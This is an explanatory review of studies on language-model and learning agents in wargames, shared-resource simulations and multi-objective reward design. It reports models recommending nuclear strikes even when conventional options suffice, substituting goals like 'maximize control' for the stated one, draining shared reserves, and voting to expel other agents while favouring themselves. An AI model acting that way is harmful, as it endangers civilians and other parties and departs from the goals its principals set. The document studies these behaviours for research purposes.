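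GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war, valued at 1000, twice, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. Those actions were valued at 950 and 725. Only Gemini chose full-scale war, and it did so once. If we count GPT-5.2's two accidents at the values it chose, its median peak under a deadline falls from 900 to about 790, which is still far above 175.

Payne's figure of 95% for games with tactical nuclear use may also be too high. It includes every game with an action valued at 450 or more, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities and preparations for a strike. A game could therefore count as nuclear use only because one side made an extreme threat.

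### Three explanations for escalation

There are two alternatives to League and Dawson's goal hypothesis. One is Payne's, which emphasises the dispositions that models acquire in training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers commonly train it further on human ratings of its answers. Payne suggests that this further training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that a deadline can overcome the habit without erasing it. Even when GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons, it described its strikes as limited to military targets.

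Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that language models may escalate because of the texts they are trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires others to believe them, while the private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely become available for training. The training data would therefore contain many examples of escalation and few of how to accept a limited defeat. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but acknowledge that it is hard to know how much each kind of text influences a model.

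The three explanations can all be partly true. A model might learn from its training texts that threats win crises, learn from human ratings to hold back, and then abandon that restraint when instructed to win. The important question is how much each contributes. If we change only the model or only the goal, any difference in behavior must come from the one we changed.

Payne's tournament already contains a comparison of the first kind. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini, playing each other, escalated to 850 within a 16-turn game, and GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575. Two copies of GPT-5.2 never went above 125, although they had received the same warnings about looking weak. When GPT-5.2 described its objective, it added "keeping nuclear thresholds distant" to the prompt's goal of preserving its alliances.

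### When a nuclear strike guarantees victory

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compared nine models given the same goal. Each model advised Alpha, a state competing with Beta for a resource, and made a single decision in the tenth and final round. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win by controlling more of the resource than Beta. Alpha could also win immediately by launching a nuclear strike that would eliminate Beta, which had no way to retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

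Touchent varied how much Alpha needed to launch the strike. When Alpha was behind, it held 10% of the resource and Beta 55%, so launching was the only way to win. Each side held 30% when they were level, and Alpha held 55% to Beta's 10% when it was ahead. The table shows how often each model recommended a launch, out of 30 runs in each condition.

| Model | Alpha behind | Sides level | Alpha ahead | Alpha ahead, prompt in Japanese |
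|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

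The goal alone did not determine the decision. When the sides were level, only a launch guaranteed victory, and GPT-5.2 always recommended one while Opus never did. For Opus, Sonnet and Gemini Pro, it mattered whether the goal required a strike. Opus recommended a launch in 90% of runs when it was the only way to win, and Sonnet and Gemini Pro launched much less often when Alpha was already ahead.

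When Alpha was ahead, the goal gave it no reason to launch nuclear weapons. Under the rules, a state gained ground only by acting at a higher level than its opponent, and Beta could not go above level 8. Alpha could therefore guarantee victory with a conventional attack at level 8. That attack and a nuclear launch satisfied the goal equally, because both were certain to leave Alpha with more than Beta.

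Some models launched anyway because they pursued a goal other than the one they were given. In one run, Sonnet acknowledged that Alpha had already won on points but wrote that "the mission is to maximize control", when the goal in the prompt was only to have more control than Beta. GPT-5.2 justified a launch as necessary to remove uncertainty, although a level-8 attack would have left no doubt about who won.

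The results in Japanese lend some support to Panda and Reddie's explanation. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that models draw on these associations when they reason in Japanese. In a further test with Alpha ahead, Sonnet received an English prompt and was told which language to reason in. It recommended a launch in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. In the main experiment, when Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned civilian deaths or moral consequences, which the prompt had left out.

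However, Japanese had little effect on the models that almost always launched in English, and none on Gemini Flash, which sometimes did not launch in English. The models almost never mentioned the atomic bombings. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appears once in 8,646 explanations. Claude Opus translated the prompts, so subtle differences in translation may have contributed, but they can't explain the result with the English prompt.

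That further test also shows how sensitive these decisions are to wording. Sonnet launched in 40% of runs in the main experiment, but in 93% when told to think and write its analysis in English, with the same goal and options.

### A list of options without a contest

League and Dawson's game also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. A list that includes nuclear strikes might make a model more likely to consider them. Studies that offered a list without a contest to win can help test this.

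Jensen and colleagues asked eight models what to do in 76 situations that could lead to nuclear escalation. Each model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. There was no opponent and no score. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear force in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, so offering nuclear options does not by itself lead models to choose them most of the time.

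These figures are not comparable with Payne's much higher 95%, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which either side crossed the nuclear threshold at least once. Even a modest tendency to cross the threshold can lead to nuclear use in nearly every game if games last long enough. For example, a player that has a 10% chance of crossing it at each decision has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of crossing it at least once in 20 decisions.

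Jensen and colleagues also found that 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in how they answered the escalation questions. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58% of answers) and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%). Strategic literature can't easily explain these differences, since all the models were probably trained on it, although their developers may have used different selections of text.

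Models' answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. A model's disposition is therefore better described as a set of probabilities than as a fixed response, and a few runs may easily misrepresent it.

In another test, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models. Several of Payne's deadline scenarios contained similar language, which is another reason to doubt that the deadline caused all of the change in GPT-5.2.

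Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models four exercises that American university students had already completed. Three were about international tensions over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth was about a wildfire. In each round, a model chose one economic, one security and one political action for every party from lists that instructors had graded by severity. The prompt contained a request for decisions with reasons but no instruction to win.

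Stability and de-escalation was the most common main theme in the models' explanations, at roughly 34% to 38%. This fits poorly with the idea that models mostly repeat the language of threats from their training texts. But in the exercises that had a second round, every model chose more severe actions in that round than in the first. The students did too, though their increase was more moderate. A model can therefore become more forceful without being told to win.

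The result is weaker evidence of how models respond to an opponent, because each model chose both rounds for all the parties in a single answer and never had to react to a rival's unexpected move. The increase might partly reflect the actions the instructors offered in the second round. Severe actions in these exercises also included economic measures and fell well short of the nuclear campaigns in Payne's games.

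All four of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results are the best test of whether dispositions are stable. It crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In Touchent's game, it launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and at every level of need. On Jensen and colleagues' questions, no model, including GPT-5.2, chose a nuclear option in more than 23% of answers. A general preference for restraint or force can't explain this range.

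However, the settings differed in more than their goals. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game and removed any possibility of retaliation, and both features could have made a launch easier to recommend. League and Dawson's own games also suggest that goals don't fully determine what models do. In their wargames set in the Napoleonic era, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the simulated world. The models seem to have repeated history from their training data instead of working out what would serve France.

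### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The table sorts existing studies by whether the players had a set goal and by how they chose their moves. It groups Payne's games with those that set a goal because his scenarios and scoring implied that players should try to win, even though the code did not state an aim.

| | Players write their own moves | Players choose from a list |
|---|---|---|
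| No set goal of winning | League and Dawson's first two tests: no war | Solopova and colleagues: more severe actions in the second round, mostly with talk of stability |
| A goal or rules that favour winning | League and Dawson's last test: nuclear war | Payne: nuclear threshold crossed in 95% of games; Touchent: launches in 0% to 100% of English runs |

The lower row shows more violence, as the goal hypothesis predicts. But the studies used different models, scenarios and measures of escalation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the goal.

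League and Dawson propose to run one version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times. They would vary whether the players have a set goal or choose their own, and whether the players write their own moves or pick from a list. All other conditions would stay the same across the four combinations. The model version must not change during the study, because a company's update could otherwise look like an effect of the goal.

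With 100 runs of each combination, a rise in nuclear use from 10% to 30% would be easy to detect, since it would be more than three times its standard error. If a set goal raised nuclear use by a similar amount with and without a list, that would strongly support League and Dawson's hypothesis. If the list raised it whether or not players had a set goal, part of the escalation in earlier studies would come from the way researchers offered the choices. The goal and the list might also interact, because a goal of winning could give a model a reason to look for a decisive move and the list could supply one. Researchers who changed only one of them could miss that.

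A study of one model can't show how much dispositions differ between models, and repeating it with the same model would only measure that model's bias more precisely. League and Dawson therefore want to repeat it with other models. Isolating the influence of training texts is harder, because it would require models trained on different texts but otherwise in the same way. Changing the language in which a model reasons, as Touchent did, is an easier but rougher test.

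The design would be more informative if it assigned players different kinds of goals: settling the border on their own terms, ending the dispute by any agreement, or keeping the border peaceful for twenty years. If nuclear use rose under all three, having a fixed goal would be part of the problem. If it rose only when players had to prevail, the problem would be requiring them to win.

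## When does a long-run objective keep a shared resource alive?

An agent that wants good harvests for years has a reason to let the stock regrow. That reason may be enough if the agent owns the resource alone. If it shares the resource, it also has to know how much the whole group can take, and it has to expect the others to hold back.

### A lake that refills

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language models share a resource. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good.

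If the five agents take 10 tons each per month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so they can continue forever. If they take 12 each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. After another catch of 60, 20 tons remain and grow back to 40, and the agents take all of that in the third month. They catch 160 tons in total, less than the 200 they would have caught in four months at 10 each.

| Plan for the five agents | Total catch over 12 months | Fish in month 13 |
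|---|---|---|
| 8 tons each every month | 480 | 100 |
| 10 tons each every month | 600 | 100 |
| 12 tons each until the fish run out | 160 | 0 |
| 10 tons each for 11 months, then everything | 650 | 0 |
| Everything in the first month | 100 | 0 |

An agent that controlled all five boats and wanted the largest catch over a known span of 12 months would hold back for 11 months and empty the lake in the last. An agent with the maintenance goal of keeping the lake productive would behave identically for the first 11 months, but it would still stop at 50 tons in the last month and so give up 50 tons.

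Sharing the lake makes restraint harder. If there is no last month, a sole owner can take 50 tons a month forever or 100 tons once, and it holds back if its discount factor γ is above 0.5. If five agents share the lake and four of them take 10 tons each, the fifth can take 10 tons a month forever or 60 tons at once. It holds back only if 10/(1 − γ) is at least 60, which requires a γ of at least 0.83. With 100 agents, the threshold is 0.99. An agent that expects the others to empty the lake this month gains nothing by holding back, however patient it is.

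### The first tests with language models

In GovSim, the agents choose their catches privately and at the same time. They then see what everyone took and can discuss it. Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. They also built two versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river.

GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs across the three versions, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept it going that long, and most of these used it up in the first month.

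Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models failed to foresee how their catches would affect the stock. So they tried universalisation, a kind of moral reasoning in which people ask what would happen if everyone did the same. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), they told agents in an added prompt that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups that received this prompt lasted significantly longer.

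The prompt gave the agents the sustainable catch and left their goal unchanged, so the improvement suggests that the models had trouble calculating it. It is weaker evidence of whether they gave weight to the result.

In another test, which did change a goal, four GPT-4o agents played together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 units to 35. Some of this drop may have occurred because the newcomer had not seen the earlier months. In one run, the others persuaded it to take less.

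### Newer models drain a shared battery

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a goal with no stated end. Four copies of the same model each managed a site that generated and used electricity, and could draw on a shared reserve at night. Each agent's goal was to keep its own service going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce everyone's future supply, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the run would stop after 24 rounds.

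Each agent needed 10 kWh a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, so the four together were short by 11 kWh a round. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and, like many fish stocks, regrew fastest when half full. The researchers varied only how fast it regrew.

The table shows the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a proportion of that level. A value of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half, and 1 would mean it was always empty. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

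| Model | Regrowth up to 13.75 kWh | Up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The models preserved the reserve when it regrew enough to meet their full need, and overdrew it when it did not. With the slowest regrowth, the reserve practically ran out at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. Yet need exceeded regrowth by only 1.83 kWh a round. Each agent could have closed its share of the gap by cutting its use by about 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of its nightly demand.

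Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish optimisers in the same situation would preserve the reserve at every rate of regrowth if their discount factor were 0.95, so selfishness alone does not explain the depletion. With a discount factor of 0.90, they would drain the reserve about as badly as the language models did. The models therefore acted like impatient agents, although their instructions told them to think of the whole run. This comparison is rough because the calculation considered only simple policies with fixed proportions and found an approximate equilibrium.

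An agent can also act impatiently without being impatient. The same pattern could come from poor planning, misunderstanding how the reserve regrows or failing to coordinate, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Extra reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 when the reserve regrew most slowly, so better planning probably helped there, but it made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

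### Kings who take everything

The case for poor foresight is stronger when one agent chooses last. In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four copies of a model shared a pool of $120, and whatever they left doubled after each round, up to $120. An agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left. In one version, all four chose at once and could take up to $30 each. In a second, a "boss" with the same limit chose after seeing what the other three had taken. In a third, a "king" chose last and had no limit.

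The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, in five runs each.

| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A king gains very little by emptying the pool. Suppose the other three take $45 between them and leave $75. If the king takes all $75, it earns $25 and the game ends. If it takes only $15, it earns $5 from that and $15 from its share of the remaining $60, and the pool grows back to $120, so the king can earn $20 every round. With even one more round to play, a selfish king does better by waiting unless its discount factor is below 0.2.

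GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed in the first round of every run. The kings' own payoffs were poor, as were everyone else's. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, which is the same plan that earns 650 tons in the fishery.

GPT-4o had a perfect record among equals in Borah's game but scored 53% in GovSim. This may be because Borah's payoff directly rewards agents for what they leave behind, so even an agent that ignores the future has less to gain by taking more. Taking an extra $3 earns the agent $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by $0.75. The games also differ in the number of agents and the limit on what each can take.

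### Holding back without talking

Even an agent that understands the stock has to guess what the others will do. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed communication from GovSim and varied only the reasoning steps that agents had to follow. Five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played 50 games with each of three versions of those steps. The survival figures below appear to be the average share of the 12 months for which the resource lasted.

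| Reasoning steps | Survival in the fishery | Survival, all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the situation and act | 47% | 27% |
| Predict the others' actions, then choose the best reply | 63% | 32% |
| Infer the others' intentions, then complement them | 29% | 16% |
| Work out how the group should divide the resource, then take one's own part | 99% | 85% |

Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting the other agents' actions backfires. An agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first, and all five agents reason this way because they are copies. The argument fits the third row, but agents that predicted actions did slightly better overall than agents that made no predictions.

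The last method gave the agents a way to coordinate and also had them consider whether anything one agent took was lost to the rest. Agreeing on equal shares helps only if the agents divide the right total. When the researchers removed the step about roles, agents divided the lake's full capacity instead of the part that would regrow, and overall survival fell to 58%.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds the question "what if everyone did this?" into a learning algorithm. Each agent counts only its own reward, but it updates its estimate of an action's value only on steps when every agent chose that action. In the prisoner's dilemma, it therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and never learns what exploiting a cooperator earns, so it cooperates.

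In the GovSim fishery, groups of up to 200 such agents learned to sustain the fish stock with equal catches. Large groups rarely choose equal catches by chance. If five agents chose at random among 11 possible catches, all five would match about once in 14,600 steps. The larger groups therefore coordinated their random exploration. The method also needs a game in which all agents are in the same position, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it is vulnerable to defection. One agent that learned in the ordinary way could exploit the others, which would continue to limit their catches.

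### Laws for a shrinking lake

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let language models sharing a fishery in GovSim make their own rules, as people who share fisheries often do. Agents could propose laws as short computer programs that, for example, capped catches, moved fish between accounts or expelled a member. A law that passed by majority vote took effect automatically. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a month, and one that ran out of catch and savings dropped out permanently.

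Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs each, in three lakes. The table shows how often a group reached the twelfth month without anyone starving.

| Lake's capacity | Final sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | No starvation: without laws / with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% / 75% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5% / 5% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% / 2.5% |

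In the first lake, the agents had 15 tons a month to spare, but almost half of the groups without laws still failed. Lawmaking seemed to help there, but the improvement was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). Lawmaking made almost no difference in the other two lakes.

The smallest lake could feed exactly four agents. A group could therefore save itself by passing a law to expel one agent early, and Rehm counted that as success so long as nobody starved. Laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed.

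Agents' reluctance to approve expulsions depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm put one expulsion law from an earlier run to 2,400 new votes, with variations. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Agents also favored themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3% when it named Qwen's agent.

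Two changes each raised success in the smallest lake to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. One was more reasoning before proposals and votes, and all 11 of its successes involved expelling members. The other was a treasury that started with 100 tons, which the agents could distribute by law, and 10 of its 11 successes kept all five members. A designer who asks agents to "keep the community going" would probably much prefer the treasury successes, but Rehm's scoring counts both as satisfying the instruction. A maintenance goal has to specify whether to maintain the lake, the group or every member of it.

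### Rewards that protect an orchard

Researchers have also changed the rewards of agents that learn by trial and error, often in games about a shared harvest. In the game Harvest, agents walk around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. A picked apple can grow back only if other apples remain within three squares. An agent can also punish another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

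Pérolat and colleagues (2017) studied what learning agents do in this kind of commons, and Hughes and colleagues (2018) added inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards that economists had proposed to explain human behaviour. For two agents, the usual formula is

score = own reward − a × (amount behind the other) − b × (amount ahead of the other)

The second term represents envy and the third guilt. Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, and one agent collects 6 apples while the other collects 2. The first agent scores 6 − 0.25 × 4 = 5 and the other scores 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. If both collect 6, each scores 6, even if that strips every tree. The penalty discourages unequal harvesting, so it can protect the orchard only when overharvesting is unequal.

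Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a dislike of inequality with concern for the other agent. For two agents, their objective is

score = [α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The selfishness coefficient α sets how much an agent's own outcome counts, and at α = 1 the agent is entirely selfish. The fairness coefficient ρ sets how much inequality lowers the score. At ρ = 1 the score is a plain weighted average, and lower values penalise inequality more. With α = 0.5, outcomes of 10 and 2 score 6 at ρ = 1, the same as outcomes of 6 and 6, but only 5.4 at ρ = 0.6. The outcomes are the agents' discounted future returns, whereas the earlier version of inequity aversion that Wei and colleagues used for comparison was based on rewards the agents had already received.

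Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Harvest with this objective, setting α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.6, and with three other objectives. At these settings, when both agents have the same return, each agent's objective weights a gain to the other about 2.3 times as much as a gain to itself. Equality runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1.

| Objective | Apples per step, both agents | Equality |
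|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Own reward | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 0.43 | 0.93 |

Agents with the combined objective collected apples at an almost constant rate throughout the game. The other three pairs slowed down as the game went on, and by the end hardly any apples were left. The selfish pair shared its rewards most equally, which fits the point that an inequity penalty doesn't correct overharvesting when both agents do it at the same rate.

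When Wei and colleagues varied one coefficient at a time, making agents less selfish prevented the decline in harvests. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 in groups of five made no significant difference. Concern for the other agent therefore seems to be the main reason harvests did not decline.

It's less clear why the agents that maximised the average reward did worse, since they also counted each other's losses. They may have needed to weigh the other's losses more heavily than their own, or they may simply have learned less well. The gap between the two methods could also be partly luck, because Wei and colleagues trained each pair in the main Harvest comparison from a single random seed, after searching for good values of α and ρ for their own method.

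### Learning a reward from examples of recovery

None of these rewards includes the number of apples left. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) tried to learn a reward that protects the resource when something goes wrong. They recorded 500 games in which two agents moved at random around a tree with 16 apples. Halfway through each game, many of the apples disappeared.

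The researchers scored each game by how well it held up under the disruption and recovered, compared with a game without it. The score covered how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how equally the agents ate and how long they went without food. It combined these with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one part is low, so a group can't make up for starving one agent by feeding the other well. For example, four parts scoring 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.78 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

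A program then searched for a reward function that gave higher totals to the games with better scores. In the version the researchers chose, the reward depended on six things:

- the number of apples left
- each agent's distance from the nearest apple (two values)
- the difference between those two distances
- the density of apples around each agent (two values)

The learned weights made the shared reward higher when agents were close to apples and had many of them nearby, and lower when the agents' distances differed greatly. During training, each agent received this shared reward plus its own reward for eating.

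The second part mattered because some of the agents trained on the shared reward did well on recovery by eating very few apples, which defeats the purpose of preserving them. A goal of keeping a stock alive doesn't give agents a reason to use it. Rewarding short-sighted agents for their own catch has the opposite problem, because it gives them no reason to conserve the stock.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the combined reward in longer games with three new disruptions: apples disappeared, regrowth slowed for a while, and one agent lost control and wandered at random. Agents trained on this reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 games, far less often than agents trained only to eat. They also ate more in total, and their games lasted longer, but their recovery score was not significantly better than that of QMIX, a standard method for training teams.

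In a larger orchard with four agents and three trees, agents trained using PPO with a reward only for eating ate the last apple in 25 of 50 games. Agents trained using the same method with the combined reward did so in 6 of 50, and average consumption rose from 16.7 apples to 22.9. The recovery score again did not improve significantly.

The agents avoided collapse more clearly than they improved on the measure from which the reward was learned. This is partly because the researchers compared 27 versions of the reward and chose one for its low rate of last-apple eating, as well as its recovery and total harvest. They also designed the six features by hand. Versions that learned from the raw state of the grid did worse, probably because 500 games were too few.

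### Training the one who hands out shares

Designers can also train whoever allocates the resource, without changing the users' objectives. Koster and colleagues (2025) did this with human players, who received shares of a common pool and decided how much to give back so that it could grow. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people in this game, then used these simulated players to train an allocator whose objective was the players' total return.

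The allocator learned to adjust its generosity to the amount left in the pool, and to give temporarily smaller shares to players who returned little. With real people, this policy kept contributions going and produced a larger and more equally shared surplus than the alternatives. Its objective did not reward equality, which was a by-product of keeping people willing to contribute. The researchers also used what the allocator had learned to design a similar policy that they could explain to players, who preferred it.

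## How can several aims or several parties' interests be combined?

Koster and colleagues' allocator produced a large total that was shared equally, but designers can't count on that. When the largest total and the fairest division require different policies, someone has to decide how to combine the parties' scores into one ranking. A single party with several aims faces much the same problem.

### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

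Suppose the agent that manages the river basin can choose from three policies. It can station troops along the river, which prevents all fighting but ruins the farms. It can let everyone pump freely, which makes farmers prosperous but leads to constant clashes. Or it can patrol lightly and ration water, which has modest results for both peace and farming.

| Policy | Absence of fighting | Livelihoods | Sum | Minimum | Product |
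|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Free pumping | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Patrols and rationing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

A reward with a separate number for each aim is called a vector reward. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. All three policies here are on the front, because switching from any of them to another gains on one aim and loses on the other. A policy scoring (3, 4) would not be on the front, because patrols and rationing prevent more fighting and do at least as well on livelihoods.

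The Pareto front excludes wasteful policies, but the agent still needs a way to choose among the rest. The most common form of scalarisation is a weighted sum. If absence of fighting has weight v and livelihoods have weight 1 − v, troops score 10v, free pumping scores 10(1 − v), and the compromise scores 4 whatever the weights. One of the two extremes always scores at least 5, so no weighted sum selects the compromise. Maximising either the minimum or the product of the two unweighted scores does select it, because each extreme scores 0 on one of the aims.

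If the compromise scored (6, 6), a weighted sum would select it for any v between 0.4 and 0.6. But it scores (4, 4), which falls short of the straight line between the two extremes, since that line passes through (5, 5). Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weights favour a policy in such a dent in the front. A designer who adjusted v to find a compromise would see the agent jump from free pumping to troops at v = 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that no policy lies between them.

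Suppose the two numbers are the harvests of an upstream and a downstream district. One policy gives all the water to the upstream district, another gives it all to the downstream one, and the third shares it through a leaky canal. The arithmetic is the same, but the weight v now sets how much one district's harvest matters compared with the other's. Many people would insist on equal weights for the two districts, though not for fighting and livelihoods. Equal weights still leave one district with nothing. To get the (4, 4) division, the designer has to use another formula and accept a total of 8 instead of 10.

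### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

Suppose the agent flips a coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The average outcome is (5, 5), whose minimum of 5 beats the compromise. But one of the two scores is 0 however the coin lands, so if the agent takes the minimum of each outcome and then averages, the coin flip scores 0.

| | Minimum of the average outcome | Average of the minimums |
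|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between the extremes | 5 | 0 |

The scalarised expected returns method scores the average outcome, while the expected scalarised returns method scores each outcome and then averages the scores. The two always give the same answer when the scoring formula is a weighted sum, but they can give very different answers when it is non-linear, such as the minimum or the product.

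The right method depends on what the user needs. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with commuters who can take a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, or a train, which costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. One commuter has a monthly budget and wants to be on time at least 75% of the time, so only the month's averages matter. Another can't be late on any day, so each trip has to be judged separately. Someone who takes the taxi and the train equally often travels for 20 minutes on average, but if they must arrive within 15 minutes, they will be late whenever they take the train.

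A policy can also alternate without randomizing. Suppose the agent stations troops one year and allows free pumping the next. This policy scores 0 every year if the objective takes the minimum across the two sides each year, but if the objective first adds up each side's scores over ten years, the policy averages (5, 5) and beats the compromise. The designer therefore has to decide how long one side can be neglected before later gains no longer make up for it. Two districts that take turns with the water may manage well if they can store grain for a year. If they can't, people starve in the dry years, even though the ten-year average is the same.

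If a single coin flip decides which district gets the water forever, the loser is even worse off. But the average outcome is the same as when the districts take turns, so an agent that scores options only by their average outcome treats the two as equal.

If only averages count and the agent may randomise, the coin flip, which averages (5, 5), dominates the compromise, so the compromise is no longer on the Pareto front. Weighted sums are then less limited than they seem. As Rădulescu and colleagues note, in problems with one agent or a fully cooperative team, mixing policies that are each best under some weighted sum can produce the whole front for randomised policies. The limits of weighted sums matter most when mixing is impossible or unacceptable.

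Whether a game with several agents has an equilibrium can also depend on whether the agents average their scores or score the average outcome. When they average their scores and the formulas are known, we can apply each agent's formula to every possible outcome and get an ordinary game, which always has an equilibrium if the agents can randomise. Röpke (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*, reports that there may be no equilibrium when agents score the average outcome with a non-linear formula. An equilibrium is still guaranteed if every agent's formula favours balanced outcomes over extremes, as the minimum does.

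The guarantee fails for formulas that favour extremes, such as the sum of the squared scores. That formula gives (10, 0) a score of 100 and the average of the coin flip only 50, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. If one such agent wants to match the other's move and the other wants to avoid a match, one of them will want to switch whatever fixed moves they choose, so there is no equilibrium.

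### Thresholds, priorities, constraints and target ranges

Designers often want to treat some aims as non-negotiable, or to stop counting gains in an aim once it reaches a sufficient level. The table gives four common ways to do this, where x is the score for absence of fighting and y is the score for livelihoods.

| Rule | Formula | Choice among the three policies |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | score 1 if x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 3, otherwise 0 | (4, 4) |
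| Strict priority | higher x wins, and y only breaks ties | (10, 0) |
| Constraint | maximise y subject to x ≥ 3 | (4, 4) |
| Target range of 3 to 7 | −(distance of x from the range)² − (distance of y from the range)² | (4, 4) |

A threshold doesn't distinguish between outcomes on the same side of it. If we raise both thresholds to 5, all three policies score 0, and so would a policy that brought both war and famine. An agent that can't reach the thresholds safely also has a reason to gamble. A plan with a 1% chance of (5, 5) and a 99% chance of (0, 0) has an expected score of 0.01, so it ranks above a guaranteed (4, 4), which scores 0.

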